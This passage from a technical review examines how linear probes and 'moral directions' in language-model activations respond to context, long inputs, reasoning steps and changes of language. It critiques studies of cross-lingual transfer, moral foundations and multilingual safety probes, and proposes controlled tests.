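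Shaw and colleagues measured only answers, but their stories would make a good test for a probe. Neutral stories would show the effect of adding any text at all. As with paraphrases, a change in the probe's score would count against the probe only if the model's verdict stayed the same.

The comparison also needs an estimate of how much the answers vary at random. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, surface edits changed 7.5% of verdicts, which was within the variation without any edit. Probe scores don't vary in this way, because the same text gives practically the same activation each time.

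Sauter and Schirmer (2026) tested the effect of relevant context in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* by rewriting dilemmas in which one option breaks a moral rule. Some versions spelled out the good that breaking the rule would do, some described the suffering vividly, and others replaced a stranger with a friend or relative. Across 22 models, most of these changes made the models 5–15 percentage points more likely to favor breaking the rule. In a survey covering 20 of the dilemmas, people shifted in the same direction, by 12.2 points for close relationships, 10.5 for vivid suffering and 8.3 for explicit benefits.

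But a shift in judgment isn't necessarily justified just because people share it. A vivid description of screams may add no new fact about who will be hurt, and moral theories disagree about whether people may break a rule for their own family but not for strangers. A probe test could start with clearer cases, such as the neighbour's emergency, and report these disputed additions separately.

Sauter and Schirmer also subtracted Llama-3.1-8B's activation for each original dilemma from its activation for the rewritten version. They averaged the differences, giving more weight to dilemmas in which the context had made rule-breaking more likely. Adding the resulting direction while the model ran increased the effect of the context, and subtracting it reduced the effect. Because of the weighting, the direction may contain a general push towards breaking rules as well as information about the context.

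The closest evidence on motives from a moral probe comes from Reblitz-Richardson's sentence pairs. The probe did well even when the label depended on the reason for an act, but the motive and the act were in the same short sentence. Moving the motive to an earlier paragraph would show whether it still affects the probe's output.

### Long documents

A probe that averages over all tokens dilutes short passages in long documents. For example, a 20-token description of a theft contributes only 0.1% of the average in a 20,000-token document. A last-token probe avoids this dilution, but it works only if the model has carried the relevant information forward to the last token.

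*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that better probe designs can solve much of the problem, although it did not study moral probes. A probe trained on long inputs had a test error of 2.38%, but training it cost 22 times as much as training on short inputs. AlphaEvolve, Google's automated program search system, helped find a design that reached 2.53% after training only on short inputs. Another successful design averages over many short stretches of text and takes the highest average, so a brief passage can stand out.

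Taking the highest score could create a different error for a moral probe. A novel with one murder would get a high score for wrongdoing, even if the user asks whether lending the book to a friend is acceptable. The researcher would have to decide whether the probe should detect any immoral act in the text or score the act in the question.

### The model's own reasoning

When a model reasons before answering, its own words become part of the context. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, asked Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to reason about moral scenarios in four steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, read each step and divided 100 points among five ethical frameworks, including utilitarianism and virtue ethics. Linear probes predicted this division from the activation at the end of the step.

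| Reasoning step | Llama: main framework predicted correctly | Qwen: main framework predicted correctly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identify the moral issue | 43% | 43% |
| Consider intentions and context | 48% | 43% |
| Consider several perspectives | 57% | 55% |
| Reach a judgment | 63% | 67% |

These probes might have been using the step number to predict the mix of moral frameworks. *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026) found that a linear probe can recover the step number from activations during mathematical reasoning. The step number could help predict the mix because, in the moral scenarios, all three models studied, including GPT-5, leaned towards utilitarianism at the third step. Huang and colleagues therefore compared their probes with a baseline that predicts the typical mix for each step. The probes' error, measured as the distance between the predicted and labelled mixes, was 22.2%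 lower than the baseline's in Llama and 16.8% lower in Qwen.

So the activations contain information about frameworks that the step number alone does not provide. But the labels come from the text the model has just written, and a probe could get much of that information from words such as "duty" or "benefit". A baseline that uses only the words in the text would show how much the activations add.

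The probes also failed when moved from one model to the other, where their errors were larger than the baseline's. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that each model represents the frameworks in its own way. This evidence is weak, because there is no reason to expect two separately trained models to store the same information along the same axes. To check the claim, researchers would first have to learn a mapping between the two activation spaces, using text unrelated to the test.

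None of this shows how a verdict of right or wrong develops, because the probes predict only frameworks. To study that, a researcher could train a verdict probe on scenarios without reasoning and apply it after each reasoning step. The fairest comparison would keep the scenario fixed and insert reasoning that favours the act, reasoning that opposes it, or unrelated text of the same length. Each argument should also appear in a version that stops before its conclusion, so that the probe can't simply detect the verdict in the last sentence.

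## Moral directions measured separately in each language

The tests of moral probes described so far all used English text. Researchers first looked for moral directions in other languages in 2022 and 2023, using sentence encoders, which are small models that predate today's chat models. A sentence encoder turns a sentence into a single vector, called an embedding.

This first wave of work relied on MoralDirection, a method from Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021), in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They put each of 64 verbs, such as "thank", "lie" and "kill", into ten questions, such as "Should I kill?" They embedded every question with an English encoder based on Google's BERT and averaged the ten embeddings for each verb. They then used principal component analysis to find the line along which the 64 averages varied most, and called it the moral direction,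 m. A new sentence with embedding u gets the score u · m, rescaled to run from about −1 (bad) to 1 (good). These scores correlated at 0.79 with the yes-or-no answers of 234 people to questions like "Should I steal money?" The better sentence also scored higher in 84% of 966 pairs from the commonsense part of ETHICS.

The calculation uses no labels, but Schramowski and colleagues picked most of the verbs because an earlier method had rated them as clearly good or bad, so the choice of verbs supplies much of the information that labels would. When they instead drew 64 common verbs at random, three draws gave correlations of 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. Many of the chosen good verbs, such as "relax", "cuddle" and "enjoy", are pleasant rather than moral, so the direction may partly measure pleasantness.

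### Five languages, before and after tuning

Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues applied the method to English, German, Czech, Arabic and Chinese in a short first report, *Do Multilingual Language Models Capture Differing Moral Norms?* (2022). In a longer follow-up, *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models* (2023), they compared XLM-R, a multilingual model, with a separate monolingual model for each language. For each language, they machine-translated the verbs and questions, computed a new direction from the translations, and scored translated versions of the questions that people had answered.

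At first they made sentence embeddings by averaging each model's token vectors. This mostly failed, so they tuned the models to produce better embeddings, using MultiNLI, a set of 433,000 English sentence pairs labelled by whether one sentence implies or contradicts the other. They tuned each monolingual model on the version in its own language, and XLM-R on all five versions. The table shows how well the scores correlated with the human answers.

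| Encoder | English | German | Czech | Arabic | Chinese |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilingual BERT, untuned | 0.65 | −0.18 | 0.12 | −0.10 | 0.62 |
| XLM-R, untuned | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.03 | −0.07 | 0.10 |
| Monolingual models, untuned | −0.13 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Monolingual models, tuned on MultiNLI | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| XLM-R, tuned on MultiNLI | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
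| XLM-R, tuned on translation pairs | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

After tuning, every language had an axis that ordered acts roughly as people did. The remaining differences between languages are small. If the comparison used all 117 questions from the original survey, the 95% confidence interval for a correlation of 0.81 is about 0.74 to 0.86.

The failures before tuning don't show that the models lacked moral information, because principal component analysis finds only the largest source of variation. In an untuned model, that may be something like sentence length. It could also be a single dimension with very large values. In *Exploring Anisotropy and Outliers in Multilingual Language Models*, Hämmerl, Fastowski and colleagues (2023) found that two random sentences had an average cosine similarity of 0.99 in untuned XLM-R, against 0.27 in a version tuned for sentence similarity.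 One of the model's 768 dimensions accounted for most of the 0.99. Principal component analysis subtracts the average embedding, so a constant offset in that dimension would not matter, but values that large could also vary enough to hide a moral axis. A logistic regression trained on the good and bad verbs would have shown whether the information was there before tuning.

The correlations for all five languages also use the same human answers. These came from ten countries, with the largest groups in Brazil, India, the UK and the US, and no respondents were in China, the Czech Republic or an Arab country. The Czech correlation of 0.74 therefore doesn't measure how well the Czech scores match Czech opinion. If Czechs disagreed with the survey about some act and the Czech scores reflected this, the correlation would go down.

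### Agreement between languages

Hämmerl and colleagues also correlated the languages' scores with one another. Within XLM-R tuned on MultiNLI, the correlations ranged from 0.78 for Czech and Arabic to 0.95 for English and German. Between the separate monolingual models they ranged from 0.86 to 0.92. The average over the ten language pairs was 0.89 within the multilingual model and 0.90 between the monolingual ones, so putting the languages into one model did not make their moral scores more alike on average.

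The version of XLM-R tuned on translation pairs gave much higher agreement, from 0.96 to 0.98. Its training pushed the embedding of each translation towards the one an English encoder gave the original sentence, so the training itself largely produced this agreement. Hämmerl and colleagues used this version in their first report and warned that the high agreement might come from aligning the languages rather than from shared norms. In the longer paper, they conclude that such training more or less removes cultural differences. It also seems to remove errors, since the correlation with human answers for Czech was 0.85, compared with 0.74 after tuning on MultiNLI.

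High agreement doesn't mean that the languages share a direction. Suppose that XLM-R's English embeddings order acts from bad to good along one axis, and its German embeddings do so along another axis at right angles to the first. The two sets of scores,

s_en = u_en · m_en and s_de = u_de · m_de

could then correlate at 0.95, although the English direction would give every German act about the same score. To find out whether the English direction works in German, one has to compute u_de · m_en, a direction fitted in one language and applied to another. The team had the embeddings to do this in XLM-R but reports only directions fitted and used in the same language. For two monolingual models, the calculation would first require a mapping between their embedding spaces, as with the probes moved between Llama and Qwen.

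### Film subtitles

The survey questions are short and were not written to bring out cultural differences. To test more varied text, Hämmerl and colleagues scored German-English and Czech-English pairs of film and television subtitles. A subtitle and its translation should usually get similar scores. German and English scores correlated at 0.89 in XLM-R and at 0.78 between the two monolingual models.

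The lower figure partly reflects the change of model. Agreement between the monolingual English model and XLM-R was only 0.82 on the same English subtitles, and agreement between the monolingual German model and XLM-R was 0.84 on the same German subtitles. Changing the model but not the language therefore lowered agreement almost as much as changing both, and more than changing the language within XLM-R.

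The researchers then looked for the causes of the biggest disagreements. Many came from subtitles that were mistranslated or matched with the wrong line, so they filtered out pairs with poor translation scores. For each combination of models they read the 500 remaining pairs that differed most. These are some of their examples:

| English subtitle | German or Czech subtitle | XLM-R: English | XLM-R: German or Czech | Monolingual: English | Monolingual: German or Czech |
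| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pure poison. | Pures Gift. | −0.69 | 0.65 | −0.71 | −0.61 |
| I'll strangle you! | Ich erwürg dich! | −0.62 | 0.90 | −0.58 | −0.41 |
| Traitors like you! | Verräter wie Sie! | 0.72 | −0.39 | 0.19 | −0.56 |
| You're a murderer! | Jste vrah! | −0.77 | 0.38 | −0.99 | −0.97 |
| It's very generous. | To je opravdu štědré. | 1.00 | −0.46 | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| You poisoned us. | Otrávils nás. | −0.63 | −0.62 | −0.82 | 0.37 |

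No culture approves of strangling or disapproves of generosity, so these are errors. Hämmerl and colleagues traced several to single words. The German word "Gift" means poison but looks like the English "gift", and "vrah" resembles the Latin-letter spelling of a Russian word for doctor. In "Traitors like you!", both English scores are probably positive because of the phrase "like you". The researchers found no explanation for the strangling example, or for the high scores that XLM-R gave to Czech sentences containing the word for crowbar.

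Reading the most extreme pairs is a good way to find errors, but it can easily miss cultural differences. Two cultures might disagree mildly about whether adult children should obey their parents, which would produce only a modest gap in the scores. Such a pair would not make the top 500 alongside errors like a score of 0.38 for murderers. A better search would start with topics on which surveys show speakers of the two languages disagree.

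### The Moral Foundations Questionnaire

In their third test, Hämmerl and colleagues compared the models' scores with published answers to the Moral Foundations Questionnaire from the US, Germany, the Czech Republic and China. The questionnaire measures how much people care about each moral foundation, for example by asking how relevant "whether or not someone suffered emotionally" is to their judgments.

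An encoder can't rate relevance, so the researchers turned the questions into statements that they could score. "Someone suffered emotionally" should get a negative score if care matters, so they reversed its sign. They also removed negations, which the models handled badly. Some items still had the wrong sign, so the researchers reworded those too. "It can never be right to kill a human being" became "It can be right to kill a human being", with the sign reversed. They then averaged the scores for each foundation.

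None of the models reproduced the human averages or even the order in which people ranked the foundations. Scores varied between languages, but not in ways that matched the differences between countries. The mismatch remained even though the researchers had reworded items after seeing the scores, which should have helped the models.

The failure is weak evidence about whether the models represent cultural differences, because the questionnaire and the moral direction measure different things. The questionnaire is designed to measure how people rank concerns such as suffering and disloyalty when they decide what is right, and two people who agree that both are bad can still rank them differently. The moral direction measures how good or bad a sentence sounds, so a score of −0.8 for "Someone suffered emotionally" doesn't show whether suffering matters more than disloyalty.

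The models also failed an easier check, the statement "It is better to do good than to do bad", which the questionnaire includes to catch people who aren't paying attention. Its scores ranged from −0.55 to slightly positive, probably because it contains both "good" and "bad". If the method can't score this statement correctly, it is unlikely to detect how Czech and German views of authority differ.

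Even a match with the human data would have been hard to interpret, because most samples came from universities and, in the US, Germany and the Czech Republic, people within a country seemed to differ more from each other than the countries did. Chat models can at least answer the questions in their original form. *Whose morality do they speak?* (Aksoy, 2025) tests four of them with an updated questionnaire in eight languages.

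### Whether English norms carry over

Hämmerl and colleagues asked whether multilingual models impose English moral norms on other languages. Their best evidence that they do is that German and Chinese correlated more strongly with English in XLM-R (0.95 for German and 0.94 for Chinese) than in the monolingual models (0.89 and 0.91). They describe this only as possible interference from English.

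But agreement with English stayed at 0.86 for Arabic and fell from 0.92 to 0.90 for Czech. The increases, of 0.06 and 0.03, are also about as large as the differences between the team's two reports. Both reports give figures for the same version of XLM-R tuned on translation pairs, but its correlation between English and Arabic is 0.92 in the first and 0.97 in the second, and the other three languages' correlations with English are 0.04 or 0.05 higher in the second. These differences may be because the researchers had edited some questions to get better translations.

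The correlation between German and Chinese provides another check. If each language's scores in XLM-R were a copy of the English scores with some unrelated noise, German and Chinese should correlate with each other at about

0.95 × 0.94 = 0.89

The actual figure is 0.94. German and Chinese are as close to each other as Chinese is to English, so English has no special position among the three. All three could still follow a common standard that came mostly from English text. But the correlations would look the same if that standard came from norms that speakers of all three languages share, such as disapproval of killing and stealing.

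Arabic and Czech agree less with the other languages, which might look like a sign of independent norms. A simpler explanation is that XLM-R handles them less well. They had the least training data of the five, at 5.4 and 4.4 gigabytes, and the Czech subtitles show plain misunderstandings. In many of those examples XLM-R scored the English sentence correctly and the Czech one wrongly, so carrying over the English score would have been an improvement. (Those pairs can't show how often English scores do carry over, because the researchers selected them for disagreement.)

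Translation errors are unlikely to explain why Czech does worse in XLM-R. Given the same translated sentences, the monolingual Czech model had a correlation of 0.81 with the human answers, compared with 0.74 for XLM-R. The Czech questions also scored best of the four translations on an automatic quality measure and the Chinese ones worst, yet XLM-R's correlation with human answers was highest for Chinese and lowest for Czech. These quality scores are only roughly comparable between languages.

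A more recent study, *Moral Semantics Survive Machine Translation* (Skórski, 2026), suggests that good machine translation removes little of the moral information in a text. Skórski translated about 50,000 English Reddit and Twitter posts into Polish with Claude Sonnet 4.6, then trained linear classifiers separately in each language to predict moral foundations from sentence embeddings. With all posts from a platform pooled, AUROC was 0.001 to 0.019 lower in Polish than in English, depending on the foundation and platform. Some translation errors changed the moral tone. In a post asking whether the writer was wrong to sleep with a woman to break up a couple, the Polish version used a coarser verb, which could make the act sound worse.

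Authority had the largest loss on both platforms. Skórski attributes this to differences in how Polish discourse expresses authority, but the Polish posts are translations of the English ones and keep the labels that annotators gave the English text. The loss more likely comes from the translation or from weaker Polish embeddings.

The MoralDirection experiments have the same problem, because every language's direction comes from translations of verbs that researchers chose in English. The tuning data and test questions are also translated from English, and the human answers come from a survey in English. English therefore influenced even the monolingual models through their tuning, so they don't show what a Czech or Arabic moral direction would look like without that influence. Tuning each model on sentences written in its own language, and using verbs chosen by native speakers, would give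 a better baseline.

The existing data would allow a small test of whether XLM-R loses German norms. Besides the 234 online participants, Schramowski and colleagues surveyed 29 people at a university in Darmstadt, Germany, and the two groups disagreed on some questions. On a scale from −1 to 1, eating meat averaged 0.0 in Darmstadt and 0.8 online, while having a gun for self-defence averaged −0.7 in Darmstadt and 0.0 online. If the monolingual German model matched the Darmstadt answers on such questions and XLM-R's German scores were closer to the online answers, that would be evidence that XLM-R had lost local norms. The evidence would be weak, because the Darmstadt group had only 29 participants, all aged 18 to 35.

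Research on newer models also finds that changing the language changes moral judgments without bringing them closer to those of the language's speakers. *One Model, Many Morals* (Farid, Lin and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, in six languages. The judgments differed considerably between languages, so the models were not simply applying English verdicts everywhere. Yet the models generally did best in English, even when the correct answers came from Chinese sources or from native speakers of each language. A model that does worse in Chinese than in English by Chinese standards may know those standards but have trouble applying them in Chinese.

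## Probes trained in one language and tested in another

Hämmerl and colleagues computed a new moral direction in every language, so their results don't show whether an English direction would also sort German acts. Xu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models*, ran the first large test of this. (They are a different team from Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan, who moved probes between the parts of ETHICS.)

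### Seven value concepts in sixteen languages

Xu, Dong and colleagues used Google Translate to translate English datasets for seven "value concepts" into 15 other languages, including French, Chinese, Tamil and Chichewa, a language of southern Africa. Three concepts come from ETHICS: commonsense morality, deontology and utilitarianism. The other four are fairness (avoiding stereotypes), truthfulness, toxicity and harmfulness.

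Each dataset consists of pairs. In one deontology pair, a city bus driver concludes either that he should drive safely or that he should not pick up passengers when he is running late. For each language, the researchers computed a difference-of-averages direction from the activations at the last token. They scored each direction by pairwise ranking accuracy, so guessing would get 50%.

A direction from language A counts as transferring to language B if

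Acc(A → B) ≥ Acc(B → B)

In other words, it has to rank B's test pairs at least as well as B's own direction does.

The team tested three model families that differ in their training data. LLaMA2-chat's data was about 90% English, and Qwen-chat's was mostly Chinese and English. BLOOMZ's was more evenly mixed, with 30% English and 16% Chinese.

Before looking at transfer, it helps to know how well each language's own direction works. These are the figures for the moral datasets in BLOOMZ-7B1, which has 7 billion parameters:

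| | English | Chinese | Tamil | Swahili | Chichewa | Hungarian |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Share of training data | 30% | 16% | 0.49% | 0.01% | 0.00007% | None |
| Commonsense morality | 92% | 90% | 83% | 74% | 69% | 58% |
| Deontology | 92% | 89% | 84% | 81% | 73% | 62% |
| Utilitarianism | 77% | 74% | 69% | 66% | 62% | 54% |

Accuracy is lower in languages the model saw less of in training. Bad translations are not the main reason, because LLaMA2-chat-7B shows the reverse pattern for Tamil and Hungarian on the same translated sentences. Its training data included a little Hungarian and no Tamil, and its deontology directions were 81% accurate in Hungarian and 65% accurate in Tamil.

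Utilitarianism is the hardest of the three in every language, including English. The two scenarios in a pair can differ only slightly. In one pair, two brothers at a malt shop either get free milkshakes or buy a giant cream cheese shake.

### One-way transfer

Xu, Dong and colleagues published transfer results only as averages over all seven concepts, so readers can't tell how well the moral directions transferred. A loss of 7 points on commonsense morality would not show in the average if four other concepts each gained 2 points.

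The averages differ a lot between models. The table covers the 12 languages in each model's training data, though for Qwen the researchers inferred ten of them from its performance. The last column covers only eight languages that all three models share.

| Model | Share of language pairs with successful transfer | Languages whose directions transferred to English |
| --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA2-chat-7B | 30% | 0 of 7 |
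| Qwen-chat-7B | 38% | 1 of 7 |
| BLOOMZ-7B1 | 51% | 7 of 7 |

In LLaMA2 and Qwen, transfer mostly ran one way, from the dominant languages to the others. In BLOOMZ it ran both ways, except for the languages with almost no training data. Xu, Dong and colleagues conclude that lopsided training data causes one-way transfer, and they recommend a more balanced mix of languages.

The one-way pattern could also come from the criterion for success. In LLaMA2-chat-7B, the English deontology direction gets 97.5% of English pairs right, and the Hungarian one gets 81.4% of Hungarian pairs right. A Hungarian direction that scored 95% in English would therefore count as a failure, while an English direction that scored 82% in Hungarian would count as a success. The researchers considered this and replied that directions often failed to transfer from a language with higher accuracy to one with lower accuracy.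 That is true, but in this model about 55% of transfers to a language with lower accuracy succeeded, compared with about 6% of transfers to one with higher accuracy.

The share of successes is also a poor measure of how much the languages have in common. If all 12 languages shared the same direction, and each language's data gave an equally noisy estimate of it, a direction from another language would beat the native one about half of the time by chance. BLOOMZ's 51% success rate is therefore consistent with its languages sharing a direction completely. LLaMA2's 30% might reflect large differences between languages or shortfalls of only a point or two. With 398 test pairs for deontology, an accuracy near 90% has a standard error of about 1.5 points, so shortfalls that small are weak evidence of a real difference. Listing the transferred accuracy next to the native accuracy for each concept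 would resolve most of this uncertainty.

In the three 7-billion-parameter models, the English and French directions for the same concept had an average cosine of 0.92 to 0.95, which suggests a lot of shared structure. This is probably a favourable case, because English and French are closely related and French has more training data than most of the other languages. Similarity between languages peaked in the middle layers, as expected if the model converts text into a partly language-independent form and then back into words.

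Part of what carries over to French may be more general than morality, such as the difference between pleasant and unpleasant text. Within English, directions for different concepts had cosines of about 0.5, although some of these concepts, such as truthfulness and toxicity, have little to do with each other. Scoring French deontology pairs with the English toxicity direction would show how much of the transfer is specific to deontology.

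Directions were also more alike between languages with similar grammar. Among languages with similar amounts of training data, the correlation between grammatical similarity and the cosine of the directions ranged from 0.32 to 0.67, depending on the model. There would be no reason for a direction that contained only moral information to depend on grammar. The cosines may partly measure how similarly the model processes related languages.

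### Choices that make transfer easier

A probe is more likely to succeed on this test than in practice. Because the test ranks sentences within pairs, it doesn't detect shifts in scores between languages. Such a shift could make the English cutoff useless for a monitor. Even with a new cutoff, single sentences are harder to classify than pairs are to rank. If scores follow a bell curve, 90% accuracy on pairs corresponds to at most about 82% on single sentences, and to less when the two sentences in a pair share a context, as they do here.

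The researchers also report the accuracy of the best layer unless they state otherwise. They appear to choose it on the test pairs, which slightly inflates the scores. Someone applying an English probe to Swahili text without Swahili labels can't choose the layer this way.

The test's biggest limitation is that its Swahili scenarios are translated from English and keep the labels that English speakers gave them. They also keep the English dataset's topics, the structure of its pairs and any shortcuts it contains. A probe that relies on bad acts having unpleasant consequences, for example, would work in Swahili for the same reason that it works in English. The test therefore shows whether a direction still works when only the language changes. The tests that changed the corpus, wording and label together couldn't isolate this. But the test doesn't show that the probe would work on what Swahili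 speakers write.

When a direction fails in another language, the model may still contain the information. *Analyzing LLMs’ Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages* (2025) tests probes that predict whether a model knows the answer to a question. These probes did worse in languages they had not been trained on, but a linear projection, which maps activations from one language into the space that another language occupies, closed most of the gap. So most of the gap arose because the model stored the information along different directions in different languages. Probes trained on a language with little data even did better on projected activations from a language with plenty of data than on activations from their own language. This suggests that text in a language with plenty of data is easier to classify, even with a direction learned from another language. That would fit the results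 for BLOOMZ, where every other language's direction transferred to English, but not those for LLaMA2, where none did. Nobody seems to have tried the projection on moral directions.

### English and Chinese moral foundations

Hu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Straight and Narrow*, looked for cultural differences in how Llama 3.1 represents moral foundations. They divided each of the five foundations into a virtue and a vice, such as loyalty and betrayal, which gave ten categories. Google's Gemini 3 Pro wrote sentences around words from an English and a Chinese moral dictionary. For "compassion", for example, it wrote about a homeless man asking for change. The narrator "showed genuine compassion and gave money" in one ending and showed indifference in the other.

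The accuracy of a linear probe choosing among the ten categories peaked in the middle layers, at 65.6% in English and about 63% in Chinese. Chance is 10%. The model's activations therefore contain information about the categories in both languages, but that information may be only about vocabulary, because Gemini had to include the dictionary word in each sentence. Hu and colleagues report no lexical baseline.

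For the transfer test, they trained a separate yes-or-no probe for each category in each language and tested it on the other language. They then computed what they call the transfer discrepancy:

δ = Acc(English → Chinese) − Acc(Chinese → English)

A negative value means that the Chinese probe worked better on English than the English probe did on Chinese. Hu and colleagues explain the largest discrepancies by differences between the two cultures:

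| Category | δ | Explanation offered |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Care | −0.28 | Chinese care includes the Confucian idea of *ren*, a broad duty of benevolence |
| Loyalty, vice | −0.29 | Chinese loyalty covers group cohesion and duty to one's family |
| Authority, virtue | 0.22 | English has a general idea of rank and respect, while the Chinese one is tied to particular hierarchies |
| Sanctity, virtue | 0.30 | English text covers many religions, while Chinese sanctity is tied to particular rituals |

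In all four explanations, a probe trained on the broader concept will recognise the narrower one, but not the other way round. Among the remaining categories, probes for sanctity as a vice (degradation) transferred well in both directions, while probes for fairness as a vice, loyalty as a virtue and authority as a vice transferred poorly in both.

These results do not test the explanations, because similar explanations could account for the opposite results. If the English care probe had transferred better, the same reasoning could have suggested that English has a more general concept of care, just as Hu and colleagues propose that it has a more general concept of authority. A broader concept would also not always improve accuracy, because a probe that classifies more sentences as care also misclassifies more sentences from the other nine categories.

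### Simpler explanations for the gaps

The Chinese dataset has 11,014 sentences and the English one 4,208, so the Chinese probes may have had the advantage of training on 2.6 times as many examples. This could explain the negative values for care and loyalty. The values for authority and sanctity are positive, so something else would have to outweigh the advantage there.

The word lists could explain gaps in either direction. The Chinese dictionary was built to capture Chinese moral vocabulary, not translated from the English one, so the two datasets cover different subjects under the same label. For authority, the printed English example is about respecting institutions, and the Chinese one is about a pupil who keeps the school rules. For sanctity, one English example is about an ancient temple "left untouched", and one Chinese example is about somebody using elegant language at a formal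 meeting. A probe trained on sentences about elegant speech might well fail on sentences about temples even if both sets were in Chinese.

The Chinese and English dictionaries also categorise some concepts differently. The Chinese data lists an official with "clean hands" who refuses bribes under loyalty, while an English list would normally put honesty about money under fairness. It also lists organising a protest as a vice under authority. Hu and colleagues cite both cases to explain why these categories transferred poorly, and they take them as signs of cultural difference. The dictionaries may well reflect such a difference, but a probe would lose accuracy on these items however the model represented loyalty, so the loss is evidence about the dictionaries rather than the model.

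The generated sentences also add noise, because nobody checked them on a large scale. For one English example of disloyalty, Gemini had to use the word "infidel" and wrote "I criticized the infidel for undermining our goals", in which the narrator is loyal. In the Chinese example for the same category, the narrator plunders the country for personal gain. If these examples are typical, the English loyalty-vice probe was trained on less consistent sentences than the Chinese one, which could produce a negative value even if the model represents betrayal the same way in both languages.

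Finally, δ could be large because the probe's scores shift past the cutoff when the language changes, even if the probe still ranks the sentences well. Hu and colleagues don't report AUROC, which would show this, and they give the transfer accuracies only in a chart.

A decisive control would translate each dataset into the other language, cut all four sets to the same size, and change one thing at a time:

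| Train on | Test on | What changes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| English word list, in English | English word list, in Chinese | Language |
| English word list, in English | Chinese word list, in English | Word list |
| English word list, in English | Chinese word list, in Chinese | Both, as in the published test |

Each test would also have to run with the training and test sets swapped, to give a δ for every row. If the second row reproduced the published gaps, the word lists would explain them, because the language stayed the same. If the first row reproduced them, the model would really treat the two languages differently. That difference might still not be cultural, since Llama 3.1 was trained on much more English than Chinese. To test the explanation about *ren*, researchers could write sentences about duties that *ren* includes and the English idea of care leaves out, such as a ruler's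 duty to his people. If the explanation is right, a care probe should classify these sentences as care in Chinese but not in English.

### Safety probes in other languages

Probes for dangerous content have had a cleaner test across languages. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to detect when an interaction might lead to significant harm. In a five-week student project in January 2026, Ivan Wiryadi translated the test sets into Indonesian and ran probes of this kind on them without retraining. Average AUROC fell from 0.905 to 0.896 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.897 to 0.887 in Gemma 3 12B.

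These drops are tiny. The same probes' performance fell 6–13% between the synthetic training data and more natural text, so the change of corpus hurt them much more than the change of language did. The same might be true of moral probes, which also lost a lot of accuracy when researchers moved them from short vignettes to Reddit. But high stakes may be easier to detect across languages than wrongness, because medical emergencies, weapons and large sums of money are recognisable topics, and translation preserves topics well. A conversation can also be high-stakes without anyone doing anything wrong, as when a surgeon asks about a dose. AUROC also doesn't show whether the English cutoff still worked in the other languages.

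Ermellino, Malandri and colleagues (2026), in *Safe-Unsafe Concept Separation Emerges from a Single Direction*, covered many more languages but did not test transfer. They trained a new probe in each of 16 languages besides English, using 200 prompts per language, because they regard "safe" and "unsafe" as categories that differ between languages. In Llama-3.2-3B, the logistic regression probes had F1 scores from 0.75 for Arabic to 0.84 for German. If half of the test prompts are unsafe, a probe that flags everything scores 0.67, so the trained probes do clearly better than that but still make many errors. Their results show that some information about safety is available in every language. Running the German probe on the Arabic prompts would show whether this information lies along the same direction in both languages. The only extra step would be to read all the languages at the same layer.

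In his study of translated Reddit and Twitter posts, Skórski also never tested his English classifiers on Polish posts, or his Polish classifiers on English posts. They would probably have transferred, since the English and Polish versions of a post had an average cosine similarity of 0.89, compared with about 0.30 for unrelated posts. However, his sentence encoder, LaBSE, was trained to produce comparable vectors across languages, so successful transfer would be weak evidence about language models without that training.

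### Verdicts that differ between languages

Farid and colleagues tested 13 models on benchmarks that originated in English and found that verdicts in English differed from those in Spanish for 18% of items, Russian for 20%, and Chinese for 21%. If moral directions carry over between languages, one might expect models to give the same verdicts in each.

Some of the differences come from the models' trouble with the languages rather than their moral views. On dilemmas that native speakers wrote and judged in each language, the models' average F1 was 0.75 in English, 0.62 in Chinese, 0.47 in Arabic and 0.32 in Hindi. Each score averages the F1 of the two possible answers, weighted by how common each answer is. If both answers are equally common, a model that always picks the same one scores 0.33, about the same as the Hindi result. Missing answers may also contribute. In one example from Farid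 and colleagues, the model gives no usable verdict in Hindi.

That example also shows how a verdict can change without a change in values. The narrator stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking herself, and the model has to judge whether this is a reasonable explanation. It answers yes in Chinese, English, Russian and Spanish. In Arabic it answers no, reasoning that the trainer can no longer train effectively, so continuing with her would be pointless. This seems to reflect a muddled reading of the situation rather than an Arab view about fairness to trainers. In Russian the model gives the usual verdict but similarly misreads the break as a sign that the trainer is inefficient.

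On the Chinese benchmark, the models' highest average score was 0.51, in Russian, and they scored slightly higher in English than in Chinese. Random answers would score about 0.50 if right and wrong actions are equally common in the benchmark. The order of the languages is therefore almost no evidence of whose norms the models follow.

The models' explanations seem to vary less across languages than their verdicts, which often differ. Farid and colleagues had Llama-3.3-70B rate the ethical frameworks in the reasoning of Qwen3.5-27B, the model with the best overall scores. Utilitarian considerations were the most common in five of the six languages, and duties were in Hindi.

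### How a shared direction can give different verdicts

A direction ranks acts by score, and a cutoff turns those scores into verdicts. Suppose a model ranks acts the same way in English and Russian but gives every act a slightly lower score in Russian. It would get every pair in Xu, Dong and colleagues' test right in both languages. But if both languages used the same cutoff, the verdict would change for every act whose score was above the cutoff in English and below it in Russian. If scores follow a bell curve and the cutoff is at the middle of the English scores, a shift of half a standard deviation changes 19% of verdicts, which is about as large as the disagreement between English and Russian.

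Noise has a similar effect. If the scores in two languages have a correlation of r, and each cutoff is at the median, the share of acts with different verdicts is

arccos(r) / π

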